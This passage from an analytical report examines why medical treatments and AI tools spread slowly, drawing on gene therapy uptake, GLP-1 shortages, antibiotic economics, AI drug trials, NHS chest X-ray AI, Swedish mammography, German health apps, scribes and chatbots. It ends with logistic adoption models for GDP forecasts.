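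Few patients have had either treatment. The figures below come from Vertex's annual results, Wilder's *Vertex Pharmaceuticals Q3 Earnings Call Highlights* (2026) and the Thalassaemia International Federation, a patients' organisation. The Casgevy figures include people with beta thalassaemia, a related disorder.

| Treatment and period | Enrolled or started | First cell collection | Treated |
|---|---|---|---|
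| Casgevy, 2025 only | – | 147 | 64 |
| Casgevy, launch to autumn 2026 | over 750 | – | about 200 |
| Lyfgenia, approval to 23 March 2026 | 336 | 124 | 67 |

Wilder gives the 200 Casgevy infusions as the number for the third quarter of 2026 alone, which can't be right. Vertex earned $116 million from 64 infusions in 2025, or about $1.8 million each. At that price, 200 infusions would have brought in $360 million, but the quarter's revenue was $99 million, which implies about 55. Total revenue since the start of 2025 implies about 185. BioSpace's *Sickle Cell Gene Therapies Casgevy and Lyfgenia Still Lacking Traction* reports more than 100 patients for Lyfgenia, but Genetix seems to have reached that number in 2025 by counting Lyfgenia together with Zynteglo, its treatment for beta thalassaemia.

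By early 2026 Vertex counted more than 60,000 eligible patients in the countries that had approved Casgevy, so about one in 300 eligible patients has received it. Payment problems explain less of this low uptake than one would expect from the price. Vertex reports that about 90% of American patients have reimbursed access, and Genetix reports a similar share. In 33 states, Medicaid, which covers many Americans with sickle cell disease, has agreed to prices tied to results. Even with this access, securing payment for an individual patient can involve a long argument, and Managed Healthcare Executive (2025) lists cost among the reasons for low uptake.

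The treatment itself is a strong deterrent. Patients may need several rounds of cell collection, then wait months while the company makes and tests their product. Before the infusion, they need chemotherapy strong enough to clear their bone marrow, which can leave them infertile. They also spend weeks in hospital. A patient whose disease is tolerable may reasonably decline. Vertex is working on gentler chemotherapy but had not tested it in people by August 2026.

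Among Lyfgenia's patients, 212 had enrolled but not had cells collected, compared with 57 between collection and treatment. Most of those waiting were therefore still at the stage before manufacturing, when patients deal with insurers, fertility clinics and hospital schedules. Some had enrolled only recently, since enrolment roughly doubled in 2025. A factory at full capacity can also delay collection, and Genetix planned to double its manufacturing capacity by mid-2026, according to BriefGlance's *Genetix Touts Profitability, Plans Major Gene Therapy Expansion*. So manufacturing contributes to the delay, but the burden on patients and the capacity of treatment centres probably matter more.

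Regulators have recently moved much faster than hospitals. In July 2026 the FDA (2026) extended its approval of Casgevy to children as young as two. Vertex (2026) reported that the decision took 53 days and made about 5,500 more patients potentially eligible. At 55 infusions a quarter, treating those children alone would take 25 years. Pinching (2026) reported in *Vertex wins MHRA backing for wider Casgevy use* that in November Britain extended authorisation and payment to children aged 5 to 11.

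### The GLP-1 shortages

Production was almost the whole problem with the GLP-1 drugs, which imitate a gut hormone and treat diabetes and obesity. Novo Nordisk's semaglutide, sold as Ozempic and Wegovy, was in shortage in the United States from 2022 until February 2025. Eli Lilly's tirzepatide, sold as Mounjaro and Zepbound, was in shortage there from December 2022 until late 2024. The companies could make the active ingredient, but they also had to fill millions of injection pens under sterile conditions. Disruptions to Wegovy's supply began in late 2021, when a contractor stopped filling pens to fix problems at its factory.

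Both companies spent heavily to catch up. Novo Nordisk's parent bought the contract manufacturer Catalent for $16.5 billion and sold three of its filling plants to Novo for $11 billion. Novo also announced a $4.1 billion plant in North Carolina, and Lilly committed $9 billion to a site in Indiana. Most of this money came too late to end the shortages. The Catalent deal closed only in December 2024, and Novo expected to finish the North Carolina plant between 2027 and 2029. The supply that ended the shortages must have come mostly from earlier expansions and extra contractors.

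Insurers often refused to pay for weight-loss drugs, and the law barred Medicare from covering them for that purpose. These limits reduced demand, so better coverage during the shortage would have made the queue longer. Even with customers waiting, two of the world's richest drug companies needed two to three years to expand production of drugs they already knew how to make. Once supply recovered, price and competition became the main constraints, and in September 2025 Novo announced 9,000 job cuts.

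### An antibiotic that worked

In June 2018, the FDA approved plazomicin, an antibiotic from the small Californian company Achaogen, for complicated urinary tract infections. In a trial of 609 patients, about 82% of those given plazomicin were cured at the follow-up visit, compared with 70% of those given meropenem, a standard treatment. A smaller trial tested plazomicin against infections that resist most other drugs. Four of the 17 patients given plazomicin died or had serious complications, compared with ten of the 20 given colistin, an older drug. The FDA judged this trial too small to support approval for bloodstream infections.

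Achaogen filed for bankruptcy in April 2019, ten months after its drug plazomicin was approved. Andrew Jacobs reported in the New York Times that the company had spent 15 years and a billion dollars getting the drug to market. Plazomicin earned less than $1 million in 2018. A few months after the bankruptcy, the World Health Organization added the drug to its list of essential medicines.

New antibiotics sell poorly because doctors have good reasons not to use them. The more often bacteria encounter a drug, the sooner resistance spreads, so hospitals save new antibiotics for infections that nothing else can treat. Those infections are still fairly rare, a course lasts a week or two, and old antibiotics cost very little. American hospitals also pay for the drug out of the fixed sum they receive for the patient's stay. Suppose 3,000 patients a year need a new antibiotic and a course costs $5,000.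 The company takes in $15 million a year, which may not cover its factory, its sales staff and the safety studies that regulators require after approval.

Plazomicin doesn't fit the test for friction well, because no rule stopped a willing hospital from buying it. Hospitals that kept it in reserve were practising good medicine. The market failed because hospitals paid only for the doses they used, while everyone benefited from having the drug available. Pear Therapeutics, by contrast, had patients when it went bankrupt, but their insurers wouldn't pay for its products.

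### AI-found antibiotics and the subscription model

AI has made the first step of antibiotic discovery much cheaper. In *A Deep Learning Approach to Antibiotic Discovery* (2020), Stokes, Yang and colleagues trained a neural network on about 2,300 molecules they had tested against E. coli. The network ranked some 6,000 existing compounds and identified halicin, a failed diabetes drug that turned out to kill many kinds of resistant bacteria. In 2023, Liu, Catacutan and colleagues used a similar method to find abaucin, which works against Acinetobacter baumannii, a common cause of hospital infections. Abaucin spares most other bacteria, which is good for the patient but makes its potential market even smaller.

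Researchers have since moved from searching lists of molecules to designing new ones. *A generative deep learning approach to de novo antibiotic design* (Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) reports that a team at MIT generated more than 36 million candidate molecules. The team made 24 of them, and seven worked against bacteria. In mice, one reduced gonorrhoea infections and another reduced infections with MRSA, a resistant form of staphylococcus. These hit rates are impressive, but the published evidence for halicin, abaucin and the new designs comes from laboratory dishes and animals. A company that took one of these compounds through human trials would have to sell it to the same customers as Achaogen.

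England has tried to fix this by paying for availability. In 2022 the National Health Service began paying a fixed annual fee for each of two antibiotics, Shionogi's cefiderocol and Pfizer's ceftazidime–avibactam, so the manufacturers earn the same whether doctors use the drugs heavily or hold them back. Each contract was worth up to £10 million a year for up to ten years. In 2024 the scheme expanded to the whole UK, with fees of £5 million to £20 million a year depending on the drug's value.

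The fee of £10 million comes to about 18 pence a year for each person in England. At the same rate per person, the United States would pay about £60 million a year, many times what plazomicin earned. No country of England's size can support an antibiotic company alone. American legislators have proposed a similar arrangement, the PASTEUR Act, since 2020, but three successive Congresses ended without passing it. Until larger countries pay similar fees, AI may mainly add promising antibiotics that nobody can afford to develop.

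### AI-designed drugs in trials

Rentosertib is further along. Insilico Medicine, which uses generative AI to choose disease targets and design molecules, developed it to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. The disease scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. In a trial published in 2025, 71 Chinese patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. The researchers measured how much air each patient could force out after a deep breath. The 18 patients on the highest dose gained 98 ml on average, while the 17 on placebo lost 20 ml. This is encouraging, but the groups were small, and the trial's main purpose was to check safety.

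In July 2026 Insilico Medicine announced the final stage of testing for rentosertib in *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026). In September, Insilico Medicine (2026) reported that the first patient had received a dose, and called the trial the first phase III trial of a drug driven by generative AI. Whether it was the first for an AI-driven drug depends on the definition, because in December 2025 Takeda reported success in two phase III trials of zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that other companies had designed with software combining physics simulations and machine learning.

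A recent trial of another drug for the same lung disease suggests what to expect for rentosertib. *ALOFT-IPF* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Bristol Myers Squibb enrolled about 1,255 patients and followed them for 52 weeks. The trial began in 2023 and produced its first results in October 2026. The lower dose worked, but the result for the higher dose was not statistically significant. If Insilico's rentosertib trial takes as long, its results will arrive in about 2029.

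AI-discovered drugs don't yet seem much more likely to work in patients. Jayatunga and colleagues counted results up to the end of 2023 in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024). Of 24 drugs that had completed phase I, which mainly tests safety, 21 succeeded, well above the usual rate. In phase II, which tests whether a drug helps, four of ten succeeded, about the usual rate. Ten drugs are too few to rule out a real improvement. But in 2025 Recursion, an AI drug company, dropped its most advanced drug after early signs of benefit faded in longer follow-up.

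### Why faster discovery saves so little time

Suppose a new drug takes 12 years, of which discovery takes four. If AI makes discovery *s* times faster and nothing else changes, the total in years is:

T = 4/*s* + 8

Making discovery ten times as fast (*s* = 10) cuts it to 0.4 years and the total to 8.4, so the whole process is only 1.43 times as fast. Even instant discovery would leave eight years. In the table, six of those years are trials and two are production and review that can't overlap with the trials.

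| What speeds up | Discovery | Trials | Production and review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 6 | 2 | 12 years |
| Discovery, tenfold | 0.4 | 6 | 2 | 8.4 years |
| Discovery tenfold, trials by a third | 0.4 | 4 | 2 | 6.4 years |
| Discovery tenfold, everything else halved | 0.4 | 3 | 1 | 4.4 years |

Rentosertib's history fits this pattern. Insilico took about 18 months to get from a target to a molecule ready for further testing, which it announced in February 2021. It took another five and a half years to reach the first patient in phase III.

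The calculation covers the time one drug takes. If AI finds ten times as many good candidates, companies could test more of them at once, and more drugs might arrive each year even if each still took 8.4 years. But testing more candidates would require more patients, trial sites and money. Companies could also get more drugs without these if the success rate rose. If one in five drugs entering trials succeeded instead of one in ten, the same number of trials would produce twice as many medicines.

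### What AI could shorten in trials and production

The length of a trial is roughly the time needed to recruit patients plus the time needed to follow the last one. Suppose a lung trial needs 1,200 patients, recruits 50 a month and follows each for a year:

1,200/50 + 12 = 36 months

If AI doubled the recruitment rate, the trial would take 24 months, the one-third cut shown in the table. Some evidence suggests that AI can do this. Unlu and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial of a language model that checked health records for people who might qualify for a heart-failure study. Staff using the model enrolled 35 patients from a group of about 2,200, while staff searching by hand enrolled 19 from a group of similar size. This was one study in one hospital system, and a rare disease may not have more patients to find.

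AI could also reduce the number of patients a trial needs. If a model predicts each patient's outcome from their condition at the start, researchers can adjust for the prediction and remove some of the random variation. The number of patients needed is then multiplied by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between predicted and actual outcomes. With ρ at 0.5, the trial needs 900 patients instead of 1,200. Together with faster recruitment, this shortens the trial to 21 months. The 12 months of follow-up remain, because researchers need a year to see whether the drug slows scarring over that time. A shorter measure, such as a blood test that reliably predicts lung function, could reduce the follow-up, but researchers would first need long trials to prove that the test is reliable.

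Some time savings are smaller and closer to routine use. In December 2025 the FDA accepted an AI tool that helps pathologists score liver biopsies in trials of drugs for fatty liver disease. It should make scoring quicker and more consistent, though patients still have to take the drug for months before the second biopsy. Regulators can also speed up without AI. Vertex used a voucher to cut the FDA's review of a kidney drug from ten months to six, and the decision on Casgevy took only 53 days. These are useful savings of a few months out of 12 years.

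There is less evidence on production. A July column in Bioprocess Online (2026) proposed using AI to find CAR-T patients, handle insurers' approvals and coordinate cell collection with factory slots. These uses address the delays that seem to matter most for CAR-T, but the column gives no measured results. The clearest recent gain in manufacturing speed came from biology. Springer Medicine's *Rapid manufacturing* reports that Novartis developed a process that cuts manufacturing from about ten days to less than two by letting most of the cell growth happen inside the patient. The company is aiming for about ten days from collection to infusion.

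AI could plausibly help engineers find such processes, or predict which batches will fail. But a company has to revalidate any process it changes, and a sterility test that depends on microbes growing still has to wait for them to grow. Companies can save more time by building the factory before the trial ends, as governments paid vaccine makers to do during the COVID-19 pandemic. If the trial then fails, the company may have no use for the factory, so few companies do this unless someone else promises to share the loss.

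## Adoption where no billing code is needed

Some medical AI software needs neither a factory nor a billing code, yet it does not always spread quickly. This applies both to software that public health services in other countries buy from a budget and to American tools that nobody bills for. If missing codes were the main reason American clinics use so little medical AI, adoption should be fast in both cases.

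### Chest X-rays in England

In July 2023 the English National Health Service (NHS) launched a £21 million fund for AI that analyses chest X-rays and CT scans, mainly to find lung cancer sooner. The money, averaging about £318,000 per trust, went to 66 of the 124 acute hospital trusts that run England's hospitals. The trusts belonged to 12 regional imaging networks, which chose the software.

Researchers led from University College London studied the programme through 51 interviews, 57 observed meetings and training sessions, and 166 documents. In *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues (2025) report that the networks were supposed to agree contracts by November 2023 and start using the software in December. The three networks they studied most closely signed in March, May and September 2024. By November 2024,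 24 of the 66 trusts were using AI on patients' scans, and by June 2025, nearly two years after the launch, 43 were. The remaining third still had no working tool, although funding was available and no billing code was needed.

Buying the software took much of that time. Each network received four to nine bids, with so much technical paperwork that some panel members doubted they could tell the products apart. Losing bidders questioned the decisions, alleged bias and in some cases brought legal challenges. In the ten networks in the research, 16 companies bid and two won. The networks had no authority to sign contracts for their trusts, which added several weeks.

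Installation was slow because the trusts stored their scans on different systems, so engineers often had to repeat work at each trust. Trusts also had their own forms for patient safety and data protection, and many wouldn't or couldn't process another trust's version. Some approval committees met rarely. Staff had to fit all this around their clinical work during a busy winter, so installation was also delayed by the pressure the software was meant to relieve. Trusts with a dedicated project manager made better progress.

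Staff at an American hospital would recognise most of these problems, and a new Medicare code wouldn't solve any of them. Duplicate safety forms are a fairly clear example of institutional friction. But whether the delay harmed patients depends on how much the software helps them, and the best trial so far found less benefit than the NHS had hoped.

In *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) tested software that moves suspicious X-rays to the front of the radiologist's queue. Five trusts switched the prioritisation on or off at random from day to day, and the analysis covered 93,326 X-rays requested by family doctors. The median wait for a report fell from 47 hours to 34. But patients waited a median of 53 days for a CT scan either way, and those with lung cancer were diagnosed after 44 days with prioritisation and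 46 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The likely reason is that hospitals couldn't arrange the next scan any faster. UCLH (2026), the London hospital group that led the trial, points out that the trial left the usual care pathway unchanged. In an earlier, smaller study without AI, by members of the same team, a radiographer read the X-ray immediately and could send the patient for a CT scan the same day. That cut the median time to diagnosis from 63 days to 32.

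The software may be more useful as a second reader. Of the 558 patients with lung cancer, 53 had an X-ray that the radiologist reported as normal and the AI flagged as abnormal. They were diagnosed after a median of 106 days, compared with 38 days for patients whose X-ray both had flagged, so acting on the AI's result might have led to some of them being diagnosed months earlier. It would also have meant a lot more checking, because the AI and the radiologists disagreed on 30% of all X-rays, and in about three-quarters of those cases the expert review found nothing that needed action.

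Nuffield Trust's *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics* (2026), an interview with three of the researchers who evaluated the NHS programme, gives a similarly mixed account. Costs fell slightly, and the improvement in patients' health was negligible. Some trusts followed up more patients and others fewer. Many lacked the data to tell whether the software was helping. One trust had to stop using its tool when the supplier went bankrupt.

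In June 2026, less than three months after the trial's results, the government promised another £20 million to put chest X-ray AI in every English trust by 2029. In the UK government's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients*, the health secretary says the tools are already cutting waiting times. According to Digital Health's *Govt pledges £20m to roll out AI X-ray tools across NHS* (2026), early data show that radiologists now analyse scans in an average of four days, compared with eight previously for the most complex cases. These figures measure reporting speed, which the trial found could improve without leading to earlier diagnosis. Evidently, a public payer can expand a tool quickly even after being slow to install it, with weak evidence at both stages.

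### Mammograms in Sweden

Sweden has much better evidence for a different use of AI. It regularly invites women aged 40 to 74 for mammograms, and two radiologists normally read each one. In the MASAI trial, AI gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious spots for the radiologists. One radiologist read the lower-risk mammograms and two read the rest. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for almost 106,000 women, who were randomly assigned to this method or to ordinary double reading.

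| Result | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer who got a clear result | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Cancers that appear between screenings tend to be aggressive, so the last row was the trial's main measure. The 12% reduction could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%. It did so narrowly, since the data were compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. A much longer study would be needed to show whether fewer women die. Even so, this is far stronger evidence than American insurers had when they began paying for the older mammography software.

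Earlier results from the same trial showed a 44% cut in radiologists' reading workload, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. In a region that screens 100,000 women a year, double reading would take 200,000 readings and the AI method would take 112,000. At 50 readings an hour, the difference is 1,760 hours, roughly one radiologist's working year. A region that runs the screening and pays the radiologists can use that time elsewhere, which matters when breast radiologists are scarce.

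Several Swedish regions moved towards adopting the method before the trial's final results were out. Region Skåne (2024), which includes Lund, reviewed seven European studies and concluded with moderate confidence that AI plus one radiologist finds suspected cancer at least as well as two radiologists, but noted that none of the studies measured deaths or quality of life. Sjödin (2025) lists Skåne, Värmland, Halland and at least three more of Sweden's 21 regions as planning to introduce the method. By early 2026 many regions had begun, according to Kristina Lång, who led the trial and advocates the method. She said the bar to getting started was rather low because a region only has to connect the software to its existing IT systems, though the English trusts had found that step hard.

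Regional control lets enthusiastic regions start early while others do nothing. National guidance has come later. AI Sweden, the country's centre for applied AI, describes a project that ran from April 2025 to April 2026 to help the National Board of Health and Welfare develop guidelines on such technologies. In September 2026 the government asked the same board how the state could take more responsibility for cancer screening in general to reduce differences, according to Regeringskansliet's *Socialstyrelsen ska se över statens ansvar för cancerscreening* (2026).

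Other public systems have been more hesitant. The Irish Times' *AI being examined for use in State's breast cancer screening* (2026) reported that in October 2026 Ireland's health service was still "exploring" AI for breast screening, despite growing demand and a shortage of radiographers. In Britain, *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection* used a model to estimate that AI would be highly cost-effective in the national screening programme, but the NHS is first testing it in EDITH, an £11 million trial with nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites. As late as November 2026, Euronews' *Can AI help detect breast cancer faster?* (2026) reported on a major new trial of AI screening.

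Some of this hesitation is reasonable. Britain invites women only every three years, so a missed cancer has longer to grow before the next mammogram. A trial several times the size of MASAI could also show whether AI reduces cancers between screenings. But while British women wait for the results, they will go without a method that found more cancers in Sweden. Both countries fund screening publicly, so no payment rule explains the difference between them.

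The United States couldn't get the same saving by copying Sweden's budget. Only one radiologist usually reads an American mammogram, so there is no second reading for AI to replace. An American clinic would be buying better detection, without the radiologist time that a Swedish region also saves.

### Apps on prescription in Germany

Germany offers a more direct test of payment. A law passed in 2019 lets doctors prescribe health apps from a national register, and the statutory insurers, which cover about 74 million people, must pay for them. The federal institute that regulates drugs and devices decides on each application within three months. An app with promising but insufficient evidence can join provisionally for a year, extendable to two, while its maker runs a study. The maker sets the price for the first year and then negotiates it with the insurers.

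Patients activated about 861,000 apps between September 2020 and the end of 2024, according to the national association of statutory insurers. The insurers spent €234 million on them, about €272 each. First-year prices averaged more than €500, and negotiated prices less than half of that. Fewer than one in five apps had proved a benefit when they joined the register. The insurers have an interest in stressing high prices and weak evidence, but the large drop after negotiation suggests the first-year prices were generous.

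The German total comes to about 200,000 apps a year. Pear Therapeutics, the bankrupt American maker of prescription apps, had about 9,000 paid prescriptions in 2022, in a country with four times Germany's population. The comparison favors Germany because its total covers dozens of apps and Pear sold three. Still, the difference is so large that guaranteed payment probably accounts for a good part of it. But guaranteed payment did not make the apps a routine part of care. Even if every activation was by a different person, only 1.2% of insured Germans had used one after more than four years.

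Most of the German apps offer set courses and exercises for conditions such as depression or back pain, and use little AI. German doctors who want to use diagnostic AI have much the same problem as American ones. Kirchhoff, Schieder and colleagues (2025), in *Valuing diagnostic AI*, find that neither of Germany's two fee schedules pays for AI-generated results, although one pays for computer-aided analysis of long heart recordings. One of the institutions behind the article sells diagnostic software, so it has a stake in the complaint, but the fees are public. Statutory insurers pay about €10 for a chest X-ray, including the doctor's report, which leaves little to spend on software.

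Japan has gone furthest in paying for AI that helps doctors spot growths during a colonoscopy, by reimbursing it nationally. *Beyond diagnostic accuracy* (Ekmektzoglou and Rokkas, 2026) reports that American hospitals generally absorb the cost. Whether Japan is ahead depends on the clinical value of the extra growths found. Most are 5 mm or smaller, and pooled trials haven't established a clear benefit for advanced growths, the ones most likely to turn into cancer. Doctors using the software also remove more harmless tissue, 39% more in one analysis. Given this evidence, a payer could have been right not to cover the software.

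### AI scribes

Ambient scribes, which draft notes for clinicians, have spread quickly in the United States without a billing code of their own, and 73% of hospitals used them in the 2025 survey. At the Permanente Medical Group in California, more than 7,000 physicians used a scribe in about 2.5 million appointments in a little over a year. The group estimated that this saved 15,700 hours of documentation, or just over 20 seconds per appointment.

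Randomised trials have found that AI scribes save varying amounts of time. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), Paul Lukac of the University of California, Los Angeles, and colleagues assigned 238 physicians to one of two scribes or to neither. Physicians with the scribe from the French company Nabla spent 9.5% less time writing notes than those without one. Microsoft's scribe made no significant difference. Physicians used the scribes in only about a third of their appointments, which diluted the effect. If a note normally takes five minutes, a 9.5% saving is 28 seconds, or less than ten minutes over a day of 20 appointments.

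Majid Afshar of the University of Wisconsin and colleagues found a larger saving, about half an hour a day, in a trial of 66 clinicians who started using a scribe at different times. The clinicians also reported less exhaustion. NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times* claims that clinicians with AI notetaking tools can spend up to a quarter more of their time with patients. That is the best case, and the American trials suggest that a typical clinician gains less. A modest saving may be enough to sell the product, because doctors dislike writing notes and often do it in the evening.

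Scribes can bring in money too. American insurers pay more for a complicated appointment than a simple one, and the note has to justify the higher fee. A scribe that records every problem the patient mentioned makes this easier. In *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (2026), Jay Holmgren of the University of California, San Francisco, and colleagues found that physicians who adopted a scribe billed about 1.8 more relative value units a week, and insurers didn't deny more of their claims. At Medicare's 2026 rate, that is worth:

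1.8 × $33.40 × 52 ≈ $3,100 a year

If the scribe costs $2,000 a year, an invented but plausible price, the clinic profits even before counting any time saved. Physicians chose whether to adopt the scribe, so some of the increase may reflect differences between those who did and those who didn't. It is also unclear how much comes from extra appointments or work that doctors used to leave out of their notes, which an insurer would be right to pay for, and how much comes from notes that make patients look sicker than they are, which an insurer would be right to worry about.

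AI scribes have no billing code of their own, but they help doctors earn more from codes that already exist, so they are a poor example of technology that spreads without help from payment rules. In the NHS, or in a clinic that receives a fixed sum per patient, saved time or happier staff would have to justify the scribe's cost.

### Chatbots and the FDA's exemption

Chatbots have spread even further, partly because hospitals don't have to buy them. OpenAI reported in January 2026 that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness. No cleared medical device reaches nearly as many people, though the figure includes questions about vitamins and exercise as well as chest pain.

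Doctors use AI widely too. In American Medical Association surveys, the share using some form of AI at work rose from 38% in 2023 to 66% in 2024 and about 80% in 2026. These figures include scribes and translation, so they overstate how many doctors ask a chatbot for medical advice. In England, more than one in four family doctors use AI at work, according to the Nuffield Trust. Digital Health reports that the NHS is also giving Microsoft's Copilot, a general office assistant, to 505,000 staff. Copilot comes with office software that staff already have, while each chest X-ray tool had to work with a hospital's scans and pass a clinical safety review.

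American law exempts some software for clinicians from device regulation. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work from ordinary medical information, such as the patient's record and published guidelines, and give its recommendations to a health professional. The professional must be able to check the reasons for a recommendation rather than rely mainly on the software.

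In January 2026 the FDA issued new guidance on this exemption. The 2022 version said that software should offer a set of options, because a single answer might steer the doctor too strongly. The FDA now doesn't intend to enforce device rules against software that gives one recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, as long as it meets the other conditions. A program that reads a patient's chart and recommends a particular antibiotic could now reach doctors without FDA review. The hypothetical heart program would still need review because it analyses an electrocardiogram.

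The exemption doesn't cover software that advises patients. But the law defines a device by its intended use, so a general chatbot usually isn't a device if its maker doesn't market it for diagnosis or treatment, even when people ask it medical questions. The same model could need FDA authorisation if a company sold it as a diagnostic service. This gives companies a reason to offer general assistants and let users decide whether to use them for medical purposes.

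A chatbot's popularity with patients is weak evidence that it helps them. In *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions* (2025), Andrew Bean of the University of Oxford and colleagues gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems. The language models alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 35%, no better than people who used a search engine or any other method they chose. The people using the models often left out details that the models needed. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions, but the result is a reason not to judge a chatbot for patients by its exam score.

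### What the fast-spreading tools share

Some AI spreads without a billing code inside equipment that hospitals were going to buy anyway. *Artificial intelligence in ultrasound* (Kumar and Blaivas, 2026) reports that every major ultrasound vendor now offers automatic measurement of the heart's chambers and pumping strength. (Kumar works for an ultrasound company.) The person doing the scan no longer has to trace the heart by hand.

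| Tool | What the buyer or user gains | New permission | Integration | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray AI, England | Faster reports, little time saved | Approval by each trust | Heavy | 43 of 66 funded trusts in two years |
| Mammogram AI, Sweden | More cancers found, 44% less reading | Decision by each region | Moderate | Many regions |
| Scribes, US | Less writing, often more income | None from the FDA | Light to moderate | 73% of hospitals |
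| Ultrasound measurement | Less manual work | FDA clearance, which the vendor obtains | Built in | Every major vendor offers it |
| General chatbots | Immediate answers at little or no cost | None for ordinary use | None | Hundreds of millions of people |

Tools spread fastest when whoever chooses them keeps the benefit, and when they need no new permission and little work to fit into existing systems. A doctor who tries a chatbot knows within a minute whether the answer was useful, while a trust that installs chest X-ray software takes on a year of work for a benefit that depends on how many CT scanners it has. English radiologists also had to finish reading each X-ray before looking at the AI's result, so the software couldn't save them a reading the way it did in Sweden.

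The Swedish result also fits the theory that clinicians resist AI when it replaces work they are paid for per item, since a salaried radiologist loses no income when a second reading is dropped. But the shortage of radiologists would explain their support equally well.

These comparisons can't show how fast American diagnostic AI would spread if Medicare paid for all of it, because scribes and chatbots fail with different consequences. A doctor can correct a wrong sentence in a note before signing it, while a cancer that both the software and the radiologist miss may go unnoticed for two years. Hospitals ought to test diagnostic software more carefully, and regulators exempt some scribes and chatbots because they consider the risk low. If scribes had been as risky as software that reads brain scans, they would probably have spread more slowly, even without needing a billing code.

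The countries also differ in more than payment. Double reading is routine in Sweden, England has too few CT scanners, and both have a smaller software market than the United States. The measures of spread differ too, since the table counts English trusts, ultrasound vendors and individual chatbot users. The English programme still gives a rough idea of how long organisational work alone can take. It took 16 months from the funded launch to get software working in 24 of 66 trusts. An American hospital would still have much of that work to do even if a new billing code arrived tomorrow.

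## Adding adoption delays to economic-impact forecasts

A forecast of AI's effect on the economy has to assume something about how quickly people start using it. Many forecasts rest on Hulten's theorem, which holds that a small improvement in one part of the economy raises total output in proportion to that part's size. For a single sector, the rule becomes:

gain in GDP = sector's share of GDP × share of its tasks that AI affects × cost saving on those tasks × adoption

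Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything a country produces in a year. Each task counts according to its cost, and adoption is the share of affected work in which people actually use AI.

Health care made up 17.3% of American GDP in 2022 and that share is likely to grow, according to Paragon Health Institute's *Lowering Health Care Costs Through AI*. Suppose it is 18%, and that AI affects 30% of the sector's tasks and saves 25% of their cost. At full adoption:

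0.18 × 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.0135, or 1.35% of GDP

The 30% and 25% figures are invented, but together they imply a saving of 7.5% of health spending, the middle of the 5–10% range that Sahni, Stein and colleagues (2023) estimated in *The Potential Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Healthcare Spending*.

Because the formula multiplies its terms, high adoption adds nothing to the forecast impact if the saving is zero. Mammography software, for example, spread quickly without any sign that it helped patients.

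### The adoption curve

Economists have described the spread of technologies with S-shaped curves since Zvi Griliches studied hybrid corn in 1957. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse*, give the standard logistic version, which can be written as:

adoption in year *t* = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

- K is the ceiling, the share that adoption eventually reaches.
- *r* is the growth rate, which sets how steep the curve is.
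- *m* is the midpoint, the year in which adoption reaches half the ceiling.

With a growth rate *r* of 0.6, adoption takes about seven years to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling. Mammography software spread slightly faster. Its adoption rose from 3.6% in 2001 to 60.5% in 2006, which implies an *r* of about 0.74.

If everyone eventually adopts (K = 1) and the midpoint comes in year 5, adoption in year 10 is 95%, and the gain is 0.95 × 1.35%, or about 1.29% of GDP. If frictions push the midpoint back to year 12, adoption in year 10 is only 23% and the gain is 0.31%. The last column of the table uses the year-5 midpoint but caps adoption at 50%.

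| Year | Midpoint in year 5 | Midpoint in year 12 | Midpoint in year 5, ceiling of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06% | 0.00% | 0.03% |
| 5 | 0.68% | 0.02% | 0.34% |
| 10 | 1.29% | 0.31% | 0.64% |
| 15 | 1.35% | 1.16% | 0.67% |
| 20 | 1.35% | 1.34% | 0.68% |

The delay lowers GDP by almost 1% in year 10 but has almost no effect by year 20, because the growth comes later. Between years 10 and 15, medical AI adds 0.85% of GDP in the delayed economy and 0.06% in the fast one, which has nearly finished adopting it. A forecaster who adds a seven-year delay should therefore cut the ten-year forecast and raise the growth forecast for the following five years.

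With a seven-year delay, the country permanently loses the equivalent of seven years of the full gain, or 9.45% of one year's GDP, and some patients will have died for lack of a tool that already existed. If AI keeps improving and each new version reaches clinics seven years late, health care stays seven years behind what is possible.

### A delay or a ceiling

A ceiling costs more than a delay in the long run. A 50% ceiling costs the country about 0.68% of GDP each year it lasts, and the total passes the one-off cost of the seven-year delay in about year 19.

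Some medical frictions seem to delay adoption, while others seem to cap it. IDx-DR spent years without a billing code for autonomous reading, a delay that ended in January 2021. A law requiring a clinician to approve every AI prescription caps autonomous use until it is repealed. In the model by Fooken and colleagues, clinicians' influence can also cap adoption, keeping it below the level that is best for patients however good the AI becomes.

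A delay in adoption and a lower ceiling on it look alike in early data. With a growth rate of 0.6 a year, halving the ceiling has the same effect in the first few years as delaying adoption by 14 months, because both halve the number of users. The two forecasts diverge only as adoption nears the ceiling. Most of the claims data for medical AI come from the early stage of adoption, so they fit a slow start and a permanently small market about equally well.

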